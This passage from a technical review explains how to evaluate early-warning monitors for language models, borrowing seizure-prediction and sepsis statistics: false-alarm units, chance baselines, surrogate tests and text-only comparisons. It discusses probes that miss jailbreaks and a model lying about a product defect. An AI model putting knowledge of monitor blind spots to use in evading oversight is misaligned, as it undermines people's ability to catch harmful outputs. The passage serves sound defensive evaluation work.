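F is the number of false alarms, T is the number of hours of recording away from any seizure, and R is the length of the pause after each alarm, during which the algorithm can't raise another. Without the pause, a score that hovers around the threshold could trigger repeated alarms about the same seizure, which would add stress for the patient but no information. Batista and colleagues set the pause to the sum of the minimum lead and the occurrence period.

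The formula subtracts the pauses because an algorithm can't raise false alarms during them. Suppose it raises 12 false alarms in 24 seizure-free hours, and each starts a one-hour pause. Dividing by 24 gives 0.5 per hour. But the algorithm could raise alarms for only 12 of those hours, so the rate is 1 per hour. Without this subtraction, a developer could lower the reported rate just by lengthening the pauses.

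Pauses can also cause missed seizures. Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*, describe a recording in which the alarm came slightly too early to count. The score stayed high through the period when an alarm would have been correct, but the pause after the first alarm blocked a second.

The number of false alarms also says little about how long each one disrupts the patient's life. Researchers therefore report time in warning, the share of all time that a patient spends under a warning. Howbert, Patterson and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy*, set the threshold to reach a chosen time in warning. Each warning lasted 90 minutes, and overlapping warnings merged into one. One dog, with 27 seizures in 197 days, had these results:

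| Time in warning | Seizures forecast | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 67% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 74% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 89% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 89% | 3.2 |

Going from 30% to 50% added almost five hours of warning but only 0.4 false alarms a day, because many of the extra warnings merged with existing ones. The last step, from 40% to 50%, caught no additional seizures. In the extreme case, an algorithm that issued one warning and never ended it would have almost no false alarms but would be useless.

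For a language model, time in warning matters when an alarm starts an ongoing process, such as a second model checking the next 200 tokens. If the alarm ends the response, the operator doesn't need a pause or a measure of time in warning.

### How small rates add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each healthy token with probability p. The chance that it leaves one token alone is 1 − p. If the tokens are independent, the chance that it leaves all n tokens alone is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

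Pr(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, a 500-token response has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. The random alarms that De Negri and colleagues used for comparison were consistent with this, flagging about 0.01% of tokens and 5% of healthy responses.

Real scores are not independent. In Itkin's data, the best detector's scores on neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, so false flags tend to come in runs. Gao gives limits that hold whatever the correlation:

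p ≤ Pr(at least one false alarm) ≤ min(1, n × p)

The lower limit applies if the tokens of a response always exceed the threshold together. The upper limit applies if no response contains more than one false flag. For the 500-token response, the limits are 0.01% and 5%. If false flags came in runs of 20, the rate per response would be about 0.25%. A developer therefore can't work out the rate per response from the rate per token alone, and has to count alarms on whole responses.

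The same arithmetic applies to an agent that a monitor checks repeatedly. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 10 independent checks, 40% of harmless tasks trigger at least one alarm, and with 20 checks 64% do. If the developer sets the rate per check to 0.5%, at most 5% of harmless tasks (10 × 0.5%) trigger an alarm over 10 checks, however the checks are correlated.

Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole agent sessions because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Their test sessions average about 15 harmless passages. If they had accepted false alarms on 5% of harmless passages, 54% of sessions with 15 independent passages would have had at least one.

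The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of traffic, not just session length. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, their monitor flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, some of which ran to a million tokens. The main test included many harmless requests that resemble attacks. Reports of a false-alarm rate should therefore describe the traffic as well as state the unit. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and recalibrate when the traffic changes.

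### Average run length

The average run length, a common statistical measure for continuous monitoring, is the average number of healthy tokens before a false alarm. If each token has the same independent chance p of a false flag, the average run length is 1/p. When p is 0.01%, the average run length is 10,000 tokens. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces that many in 200 seconds, so the monitor raises an average of 18 false alarms per hour.

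| Rate per token | Average run length | 500-token responses with a false alarm | False alarms per hour at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 tokens | 99.3% | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 tokens | 39.4% | 180 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 tokens | 4.9% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 tokens | 0.5% | 1.8 |

The table assumes that tokens are independent and that the model keeps writing after each alarm. To measure the run length, Itkin joined all the clean responses into one long stream. A run length measured within separate 120-token responses could never exceed 120 tokens.

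If a monitor has an average run length of 10,000 tokens and its flags are independent, about 63% of runs end in a false alarm before 10,000 tokens, and about 10% do so within the first 1,000. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two stricter criteria. One limits the chance of any false alarm up to a chosen point, such as the end of a task. The other limits that chance over the entire stream, however long. A monitor with a constant false-alarm rate per token can't meet the second criterion, because a false alarm becomes almost certain if the agent runs for long enough. To meet it, the monitor would have to become stricter about raising alarms over time.

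### When to count by the hour

Alarms per hour is the right unit when the limit is a reviewer's time. De Negri and colleagues note that evaluations of hospital warning systems report alarms per patient-hour. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each alarm can handle 12 an hour, so one agent that writes continuously and triggers 18 alarms an hour would be too much. The unit also suits an agent that runs for days without a clear end to its task.

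False alarms per hour is a poor unit for a chatbot. If the operator moves the same model to faster hardware, it may write twice as many tokens per hour and trigger twice as many alarms, although each user still has the same chance of an interruption. Idle time lowers the rate. An agent that writes for 10 minutes and waits 50 minutes for a program to finish would have 3 false alarms in that hour instead of 18, even though the monitor is no better.

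The rate of false alarms per response is closer to what users of a chatbot experience, and the rate per task is closer for an agent with defined tasks. The developer has to decide what counts as one task. Gao treats ten attempts at the same case as a single unit, which suits a system that retries but overstates the burden of false alarms for a system that runs each task once.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

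A reviewer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. This depends on the sensitivity s, the false-alarm rate f and the share q of responses that fail:

share of alarms that are correct = q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × f)

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 fails and the monitor has a sensitivity of 80%. Among 100,000 responses, it catches 80 of the 100 failures. If it also flags 5% of healthy responses, it raises 4,995 false alarms, and only 1.6% of all its alarms are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 100 false alarms, and 44% of all its alarms are correct. In practice, the stricter threshold needed to achieve this would also lower sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 40%, 29% of alarms would be correct.

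Many evaluations use equal numbers of failing and healthy responses, which hides the problem. On such a test set, 94% of the alarms from the monitor with the 5% false-alarm rate would be correct.

One remedy is to have a second, more accurate classifier check each alarm before anyone acts on it. If the first classifier flags 5% of healthy responses and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.1%. The combined system catches a failure only if both classifiers flag it, so its sensitivity is lower than that of the first classifier alone.

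Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe systems of this kind that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a more accurate one. That rate would be too high if every flag led to a refusal, but here a flag only triggered the second check. In a later version, with a linear probe as the first stage, the whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. These figures include correct flags, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic wrongly flagged.

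### What smoothing costs in lead time

A single token with an unusual activation can cause a false alarm for a whole response, so Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens. Any rule like this requires more evidence before raising an alarm, which shortens the lead time.

The simplest rule raises an alarm when at least k of the last n scores are flagged. *Efficient and Accurate Epilepsy Seizure Prediction and Detection* (2026) requires 8 of the last 10 half-minute windows of EEG to be positive. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least 8 false flags in 10 windows would be less than two in a billion. The real chance is probably much higher, because whatever makes the classifier misread one window is likely to affect the next. The rule also delays every correct alarm until at least 3.5 minutes after the first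 positive window.

Another rule, called firing power, uses the share of positive outputs in a moving window:

firing power = positive outputs in the window / all outputs in the window

Batista and colleagues make the window as long as the assumed pre-seizure period and raise an alarm when firing power exceeds 0.5. With a 30-minute window that starts with no positive outputs, the classifier has to flag 15 minutes of EEG before an alarm is possible. Costa and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 0.7. In the same window, this would take 21 minutes and leave nine minutes before the seizure, less than the 10 minutes they require for taking medication.

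A long window can also miss a short failure. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in streams of queries, explains that a burst of k queries fills only k/W of a window of W queries. Likewise, the invented name "Harold Finch" takes up two tokens, so a 16-token average shrinks its effect to an eighth. Choosing a window length therefore means assuming how long the failure, or its warning sign, will last.

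CUSUM, the running total that Duan, Pang and colleagues used for reasoning loops, has no fixed window, so it can respond to a short, strong signal or a long, weak one. Itkin gives an approximation for its average delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I

Here I measures how much evidence the score gains from each token once the signal has appeared. If I is 0.5, an average run length of 10,000 tokens means a delay of about 18 tokens, and 100,000 means about 23. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about five tokens of delay. If the warning sign appears 30 tokens before the failure, the lead time falls from about 12 tokens to 7. The formula assumes independent scores, and the delay in Itkin's test was about twice what it predicted.

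Smoothing often delays alarms by less than the added wait, because it also allows a lower threshold. When De Negri and colleagues required runs of 64 flagged tokens for their adapted Mistral probe at layer 5, the median alarm moved from 76 to 103 tokens after the onset, a delay of 27 tokens rather than the 63 added by waiting for a full run. For the adapted Apertus probe at layer 15, the early-warning rate fell only from 69.5% to 67.2%.

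Other ways of suppressing false alarms can reduce sensitivity. In *Utilizing risk-controlling prediction calibration to reduce false alarm rates*, a calibrated filter cut false alarms from 5.60 to 0.45 per hour in about 20 hours of EEG. The unfiltered algorithm predicted all nine seizures, but the filtered one missed four.

### A yes-or-no alarm or a risk estimate

A monitor can also report its estimate of the risk continuously and leave the decision to the user. Costa and colleagues compared this approach with alarms in 40 patients. They trained a separate classifier on each patient's first three seizures, tested it on the later ones, and smoothed its output with the firing power method. In the alarm version, a value above 0.7 triggered an alarm and then a pause. In the forecasting version, the risk was shown as "high" while the value stayed above 0.7 and "moderate" while it was between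 0.3 and 0.7.

With logistic regression, the alarms had an average sensitivity of 0.13 at 0.36 false alarms per hour. The forecasts had a sensitivity of 0.28, and patients spent 13% of the time at high risk. The other two classifiers also performed better with forecasts than with alarms.

Both versions used the same scores, so the improvement doesn't come from better information about the brain. An alarm had to start within the right period to count, while a high-risk state could start earlier as long as it was present during that period. The rule for high-risk states is easier to meet, but it also reflects a real difference for the patient, who would still see the high-risk signal when it mattered.

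The burdens on patients are harder to compare because they are in different units. If each false alarm put a patient on alert for 30 to 60 minutes, the range of pre-seizure periods that Costa and colleagues considered, then at 0.36 false alarms per hour the patient would be on alert roughly 15 to 26% of the time. By this estimate, the forecasts also burdened patients less, probably because the high-risk state ends as soon as the score falls.

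Sensitivity still depends on the 0.7 cutoff. The Brier score evaluates the risk estimates directly:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

For each of N forecasts, fᵢ is the estimated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. The best possible score is 0.

For rare events, a score near 0 can be misleading. If 1 response in 1,000 fails, a monitor that always reports zero risk scores 0.001. Researchers therefore compare the score with that of a reference forecast:

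Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / reference Brier score

A positive skill score means the forecast beats the reference. In the earlier set of 1,000 responses, 900 have a 1% risk of failure and 100 have a 30% risk. A monitor that reports the exact risks has an expected Brier score of 0.030, and one that always reports the average risk of 3.9% has a score of 0.037. The first monitor's skill score is therefore only about 0.20, even though its risks are exact, because nobody can predict which of the risky responses will fail.

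Costa and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.19 for logistic regression and a skill score of 0.01, which is almost no skill. The skill score measures improvement over a weak reference, a random shuffle of the classifier's own forecasts. Pre-seizure periods made up at most about 7% of the test recordings, so always forecasting zero risk would have given a Brier score of roughly 0.07 or lower, and so better. Training gave the rare pre-seizure samples as much total weight as the ordinary ones, which tends to make the estimated risks too high. A monitor trained on equal numbers of failing and healthy responses will have the same problem unless the developer recalibrates its scores to the true failure rate.

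A calibrated estimate is most useful when the operator has several interventions to choose from. The operator might send a moderate-risk response to a second model and pause a high-risk one for a human to review. If the only option is to stop the response, the operator still needs a single cutoff, and that cutoff determines the false alarm rate.

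## Testing a monitor against chance and against a reader of the text

Some failures will follow an alarm by chance, even if the alarms carry no information. Informative alarms may still add nothing to what a reader could have worked out from the text. An evaluator therefore has to compare the monitor with random alarms and with a text-only monitor, which reads the same prompt and partial output but no activations. Seizure researchers adopted comparison with random alarms as a standard only after many of their early results had not held up.

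### How the early seizure claims weakened

Around 2000, researchers reported changes in the EEG from seconds to hours before a seizure. Most groups tested their own algorithm on their own recordings, and Litt and Echauz (2002) note in *Prediction of epileptic seizures* that different studies predicted or detected different points in time. The earliest change in a recording from inside the skull commonly comes several seconds or more before the unmistakable start of the seizure, so an algorithm that responded to this change could be mistaken for one that predicted seizures.

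In April 2002, 51 researchers from 16 centres in seven countries met in Bonn to compare their methods for predicting seizures. According to *The First International Collaborative Workshop on Seizure Prediction* (2005), each group had received the same five sets of continuous recordings beforehand and presented its results on them. Continuous recordings include the ordinary hours in which an algorithm could raise false alarms, most of which hand-picked excerpts leave out. The participants also wanted to agree on common terms, minimum data requirements and objective ways to compare results.

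Later, stricter tests did not confirm the early successes. Participants at the *Second International Workshop on Seizure Prediction* agreed that nobody had yet solved prospective seizure prediction. *Seizure prediction: the long and winding road*, the 2007 review by Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues that found "no definite conclusion", also set out guidelines for later studies. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that later studies followed these guidelines to varying degrees. Studies that used short or selected recordings still tended to report higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than studies with larger datasets.

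A seizure prediction contest that began in 2007 applied the stricter standards. Schelter, Feldwisch-Drentrup and colleagues (2009) describe its rules in *A common strategy and database to compare the performance of seizure prediction*. Entrants trained their algorithms on at least 36 hours of recording and five seizures from each of three patients. The organisers kept the remaining recordings and ran the algorithms on them, using software that released the data one stretch at a time so that no algorithm could use later data. An alarm had to come at least ten seconds before the period in which it predicted a seizure. A later alarm counted as an early detection, because the start of a seizure is uncertain by a few seconds. Fewer than ten entrants took part in the 2007 and 2009 contests, and Kuhlmann and colleagues report that none beat chance.

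### How many failures random alarms would catch

A random predictor raises alarms at the same average rate as the monitor, but at random times. Suppose it raises λ alarms per token, and an alarm is correct if a failure begins within an occurrence period of T tokens. A failure then counts as predicted if at least one alarm falls within the corresponding T tokens before it. If we divide those T tokens into n equal pieces, the chance of no alarm in one piece is about 1 − λT/n, and the chance of no alarm in any of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches e^(−λT). The chance of predicting the failure by luck is therefore

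P = 1 − e^(−λT)

With one false alarm per 2,000 tokens and an occurrence period of 256 tokens, λT is 0.128 and P is about 12%. A monitor that predicts 12% of onsets at this false-alarm rate does no better than chance. Doubling the occurrence period to 512 tokens raises the chance level to about 23%. The minimum lead does not appear in the formula because random alarms are just as likely to fall in an earlier window of the same length.

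Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2006), in *Testing statistical significance of multivariate time series analysis techniques*, use this probability in a significance test. If each of N failures independently has a chance P of being predicted by luck, the probability of predicting at least k of them is

Pr(at least k of N) = Σ C(N, j) × Pʲ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to N

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j failures out of N. If there are 20 failures and P is 12%, random alarms would predict 2.4 of them on average, and 6 or more only 2.6% of the time. A monitor therefore has to predict at least 6 of the 20 to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level.

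When there are very few events, a monitor can predict all of them and still fail a test against chance. In *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network*, the algorithm predicted all three of one patient's seizures, with a false alarm every two hours on average. The probability of doing at least this well by luck (the p-value) was 0.063, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

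The formula assumes that every warning has the same length. For warnings of varying length, Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2008 comparing an algorithm with a random predictor that spends the same share of time in warning. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* explains that this removes the advantage of long warnings. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* uses the simplest version, in which the random predictor's sensitivity equals the share of time it spends in warning. If random warnings cover 30% of the time, they will cover about 30% of the seizures. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* gives a formula that also accounts for the minimum lead, which lowers the chance level slightly.

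Howbert and colleagues used a test of this kind for their dogs, applying the same warning rules to the algorithm and the random predictor. In the results for one dog given earlier, the algorithm forecast 89% of seizures at both 40% and 50% time in warning. By the simplest version of the test, this is about 49 percentage points above chance at 40% time in warning and 39 points above at 50%.

Two of the nine people with the implanted seizure-warning device had three seizures each during the test, and the device predicted all six. One person spent 31% of the time under a high-risk warning and the other 3%. Random warnings lasting the same share of the time would have had about a 3% chance (0.31³) of covering all three seizures for the first person and about a 1 in 37,000 chance (0.03³) for the second.

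### Correcting for many attempts

Seizure researchers often try many pairs of electrodes and report the best one. The developer of a probe can do the same with layers, training methods and random seeds. If p is the probability that one attempt reaches a given result by luck, and the developer makes d independent attempts, the probability that at least one of them reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

The table applies this to the test with 20 failures, assuming a probe at each of 32 layers.

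| Failures predicted, out of 20 | Chance for one random monitor | Chance for the best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 8% | 94% |
| At least 6 | 2.6% | 57% |
| At least 7 | 0.7% | 19% |
| At least 8 | 0.1% | 4% |

A developer who tries 32 layers on the test data and reports the best one needs 8 of 20, not 6, to beat chance. But the 32 attempts are not fully independent, so the correct requirement is between 6 and 8. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues had the same problem with neighbouring electrodes and calculated both limits. They regard a result above the upper limit as reliably better than chance, and one between the limits as undecided. A developer who chooses the layer on separate data needs no correction.

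With a small dataset, it can be impossible for any result to remain significant after the correction. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues work through a case with five seizures, an occurrence period of half an hour and 0.3 false alarms per hour. The algorithm compares electrodes in pairs, and each pair counts as an attempt. With nine electrodes there are 36 pairs, and the best pair has to predict all five seizures for the result to be significant. With 45 electrodes there are 990 pairs, and no result can be significant, because the chance that at least one pair predicts all five seizures by luck is above 5%.

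They then tested a real algorithm on four patients with five seizures each, using 15 pairs of electrodes. The results were clearly better than chance for two patients. For another patient, the algorithm predicted 60% of the seizures at some settings, but the upper limit for random alarms was also 60%.

Contests further increase the number of attempts. The large contests in 2014 and 2016 had more than 1,200 participants in total, and Kuhlmann and colleagues warn that some algorithms may have done well by chance. The same risk applies to a public benchmark for probes if many teams submit to it and only the winner gets attention.

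### Shuffling the onsets or the alarms

The formula for random alarms assumes that they come independently and at a constant rate, but real monitors' alarms often don't. Suppose all responses have the same length, and a monitor raises no alarms in the first half and one per 1,000 tokens in the second half. Its average rate is one per 2,000 tokens. If all the failures begin late in the second half, the monitor predicts about 23% of them by chance, not the 12% the formula gives. With 100 failures, the difference would look highly significant, even though the alarms depend only on position in the response.

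A surrogate test makes fewer assumptions because it builds the comparison from the real data. Researchers randomise one part of the data, keep the rest, and repeat this many times. *Seizure prediction: Any better than chance?* (Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues, 2009) compares three versions. All three test the null hypothesis that the alarms are unrelated to upcoming seizures, but each also makes other assumptions.

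| What researchers randomise | What they keep | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure times, by shuffling the intervals between seizures | The algorithm's score and alarms | The alarm rate is constant over time, and seizures do not affect the score |
| The score, by generating a random one with similar statistical properties | The seizure times | The same two in the original version, though researchers can relax them at a high computing cost |
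| Alarm times, by redrawing the intervals between alarms | The seizure times | Depends on the version; one allows the alarm rate to change with the time since the last seizure |

The real algorithm has to outperform all the surrogates. With 19 surrogates, it has a 1 in 20 chance of doing so under the null hypothesis, which corresponds to the 5% significance level.

Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues show in a simulation how much the assumptions matter. They created 100,000 artificial patients with 15 seizures each and an algorithm that had no information about upcoming seizures. The algorithm raised no alarms for about 7 to 10 hours after each seizure, to imitate how EEG changes after a seizure can affect real algorithms. It beat the limit from the random-predictor formula in almost 80% of patients. This happened because the quiet hours lowered its average false-alarm rate, but by the time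 the next seizure was due, it was often raising alarms at a much higher rate than average. When the researchers used surrogates that kept the long gap after each seizure, the algorithm beat all of them in only 4% of patients.

The formula can fail even when the alarms really are random. When seizures were close together and alarms were infrequent, it wrongly indicated predictive power in up to 10.5% of patients, because there were too few alarms to estimate the rate accurately. Surrogates have a weakness too, since researchers have to notice a pattern, such as the quiet hours, before they can preserve it. Some studies use both methods. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* compared its algorithm with a random predictor and with 100 sets of random seizure times for each patient. These sets kept the patient's number of seizures and the distribution of intervals between them.

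Surrogates need some adaptation for language models. Giving each failing response the onset from another keeps the onsets in their usual positions, but it can set the chance level too high. Many monitors raise alarms continuously once a failure has begun, so if the borrowed onset is later than the real one, some of those alarms will count as successful warnings.

An evaluator can test a monitor against chance by using its alarms on healthy responses. For a failure that begins at token 900, the evaluator picks a random healthy response with at least 900 tokens and checks whether the monitor raised an alarm in the same window before token 900. Doing this for every failure gives one surrogate result. The evaluator repeats the process 1,000 times, and the monitor passes at the 5% level if fewer than 50 surrogate results are at least as good as the real one.

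This procedure preserves any effect of position, and picking healthy responses to the same prompt also preserves the effect of the prompt. But it does not test whether the monitor can predict when the failure will begin, because a monitor that detects failing responses from the start would pass too. The procedure also needs healthy responses that are long enough, and there would be few of these for loops in Apertus and Llama, because the typical healthy response ends before most loops begin.

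### The sepsis model and what clinicians already knew

Even a monitor that clearly beats chance may give its users no new information, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model mentioned earlier. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at one US hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model updates a patient's risk score every 20 minutes using the electronic health record, including drugs clinicians have ordered. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

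| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.63) is well above chance, but many of the model's predictions could draw on the clinicians' orders. Of the stays the model flagged before those orders, 5% involved sepsis, about the same as if staff had picked stays at random.

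Having less data earlier in a stay could explain part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues therefore compared patients with similar numbers of orders on record, and the model still did worse before the clinicians acted. They also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Before patients met the criteria, its AUROC was 0.60, almost the same as the Epic model's. Before the first order, it was 0.51, so neither model was useful at that stage.

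A probe can look better than it is in the same way, for example by predicting the sales assistant's lie when the assistant's instructions already tell it to hide the defect.

### A fair comparison with a text-only monitor

The two monitors have to make their forecasts at the same moment. If the probe scores the bridge answer at token 9, the text-only monitor should receive the prompt, the first nine tokens, and any hidden instructions or retrieved documents the model has read. An ideal reader of that text would do at least as well as any probe, so the comparison only measures the probe against one practical reader, and a weak reader makes the probe look good.

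*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much the choice of reader matters. It used a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the model would be sensitive to shortcuts in 135 families of physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.760. The alternatives were:

| Alternative to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A language model judging without training | 0.480 |
| A classifier that reads the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
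| A check that queries the model twice | 0.668 |
| A fitted measure of the model's uncertainty | 0.727 |

The probe's advantage over the untrained judge was 0.28, but its advantage over the uncertainty measure was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study can't tell whether the probe or the uncertainty measure is better. The uncertainty measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which the operator has but an outside reader doesn't. An operator deciding whether to install a probe should therefore compare it with the uncertainty measure as well as the judge.

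Simple baselines take little effort to run. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained text classifiers on single words, word pairs and short character sequences, using the same data splits as its probes. It also tested prompt length alone, and used the best of these as its text-only baseline. For agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a baseline whose only inputs are the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns so far. It also computes AUROC within each task, so a probe cannot score well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones.

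The baselines need as much tuning as the probe. De Negri and colleagues chose the settings of their repetition and confidence rules with the same selection criterion and validation data as their probes. If an evaluator tunes a probe across 32 layers but leaves the text classifier at its default settings, a gap between their scores may only reflect the difference in tuning.

Results from such comparisons vary by task. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier that counted words and word pairs identified malicious prompts with 84 to 100% accuracy, and above 95% in most tests. The probes were about as accurate, which suggests that both relied on easily recognised wording.

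*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found the opposite on a harder task. It used probes to detect a safety classifier's mistakes, including unsafe items that the classifier had let through. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of these missed items, while a text model based on words and character sequences, with the same training data and threshold, caught between 7% and 56%. The probes led by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six settings. This is good evidence that the classifier's activations contained information that is hard to get from word patterns. A language model trained to read the same text might still have matched the probes.

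An operator who already has a text-only monitor can test whether a probe would improve it by comparing a classifier trained on the text features alone with one trained on the text features plus the probe's score. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the text baseline used eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work. The probe beat this baseline by less than the margin the study required, but adding its score to the text features raised the AUROC. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding activations to the other signals raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just included zero.

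The comparison should also cover the threshold and the timing, since AUROC reflects neither. At a 10% false-positive rate, the probe in *Confidence Without Cause* missed 71% of the sensitive families and the uncertainty measure missed 64%, although the probe had the higher AUROC. For an early-warning monitor, the evaluator should set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many onsets each predicts and how far in advance.

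### When the two comparisons disagree

If a probe beats chance but not the text-only monitor, it has some predictive value, but there is no evidence that activations give better forecasts than the text. The probe may still be the better choice, because a language model that reads the whole text for every token may be too slow or expensive. The interval in *Confidence Without Cause* allows for an advantage of up to 0.14 in AUROC, so the lack of a clear difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

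A probe can also beat a text-only monitor without beating chance, and beating a baseline that performs at or below chance is no reason to deploy a monitor. For example, a probe might warn before 4 of 20 onsets when the text-only monitor warns before none. With one false alarm per 2,000 tokens and a 256-token window, random alarms would do at least as well as the probe about 21% of the time. Similarly, in the sepsis study, the simple model beat the Epic model before clinicians had acted, but its AUROC was 0.51 against the Epic model's 0.47, and chance is 0.5.

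## Forecasting harmful text

A language model that receives a harmful request may refuse, comply, or start to comply and then refuse. A monitor can forecast the outcome after the model reads the prompt, after it writes one token, while it reasons, or while it writes the answer.

### Before the first token

Ashok and May trained a probe that makes its forecast from the last token of the prompt. In one test they used WildJailbreak, a collection of harmless and harmful requests that includes jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training). They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to refuse malicious requests and comply with the rest, then used the probe to forecast which the model would do. The probe made a forecast for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those forecasts were correct.

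For the other 17%, the probe's confidence was below a threshold. Ashok and May based the threshold on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use calibration data to limit errors. In the standard version, the developer takes n calibration examples and computes an error score for each:

s = 1 − p

Here p is the probability the probe gave the correct label. For a target error rate α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 examples and a 10% error rate, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new prompt, the system keeps every label whose score is at most the cutoff. If the new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, the kept labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

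This guarantee is an average over all prompts, including those for which the system keeps both labels and so makes no forecast. Fewer than 90% of the definite forecasts may therefore be right. The February 2025 version of the paper uses the simpler rule mentioned earlier, which picks the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of forecasts on separate data are correct. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 gives 800 forecasts, 86% of them right, and a threshold of 0.7 gives 700, 91% of them right. The rule picks 0.7, but the 91% may not hold on new prompts. When Ashok and May used the rule to forecast whether a model would follow a required output format, accuracy on one dataset was only 84%. Jailbreaks are a harder case because attackers keep inventing prompts that differ from the old ones.

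The 90% figure also combines two kinds of error. In 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts, the probe would make 830 forecasts, of which up to 83 could be wrong. The operator needs to know how many of those were harmful answers that the probe had forecast as refusals. Because the instructions tied refusal to malice, the probe could also do well just by detecting malicious prompts, which a text classifier can often do too. The final version of the paper reports that a warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking by 91%. That figure is of little use without the share of harmless requests the system blocks, since refusing every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

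Probing only the last token of a prompt may also miss signs of harm at earlier tokens. When Ashok and May probed each token of a set of reading-comprehension questions, forecasts from the first quarter of the question were close to random and accuracy jumped at the final tokens, but jailbreaks can behave differently. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained final-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models. The probes caught most plain harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks, even though activations at earlier tokens of those jailbreaks contained detectable signs of harm. The probes also flagged some harmless prompts on topics close to safety. *False Sense of Security* attributes the poor performance of such probes on new data to their reliance on surface patterns.

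### After one token

Once the model has written one token, ForeSight, a method by Wang and colleagues, predicts whether the finished response will be harmful. It reduces the activations from many layers to a short list of numbers in five steps.

1. At each layer, train a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless responses, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero.
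2. Rank the numbers in the activation by how strongly they favour one label over the other, and keep the top ones that together account for 35% of the total.
3. Group the remaining numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replace each group with its average.
4. Multiply each layer's averages by a weight that reflects how well that layer's classifier did on validation data, and join the results into one list.
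5. Feed the list to a small neural network, which outputs a probability of harm. The alarm threshold is 0.5.

For Mistral-7B, this cut the probe's input from 131,072 numbers to 640 and raised the F1 score from 80.0 to 88.3 out of 100. A probe with fewer inputs is less able to memorise accidental features of a small training set, which may explain the gain.

To label the data, Wang and colleagues had the model finish each response and asked three other language models whether it was harmful. They kept only the responses on which all three agreed, which removed 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 13% of Qwen3-8B's. The main test therefore leaves out the cases that are hardest to classify, which a deployed monitor would have to handle. The average rank correlation between ForeSight's scores and how many of the three models rated a response harmful was only 0.34.

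For one class of response, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Each figure in the table is the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, averaged over five datasets. The last row is estimated from the number of responses in each class.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ForeSight, trained and tested on the same dataset | 73.1 | 76.7 |
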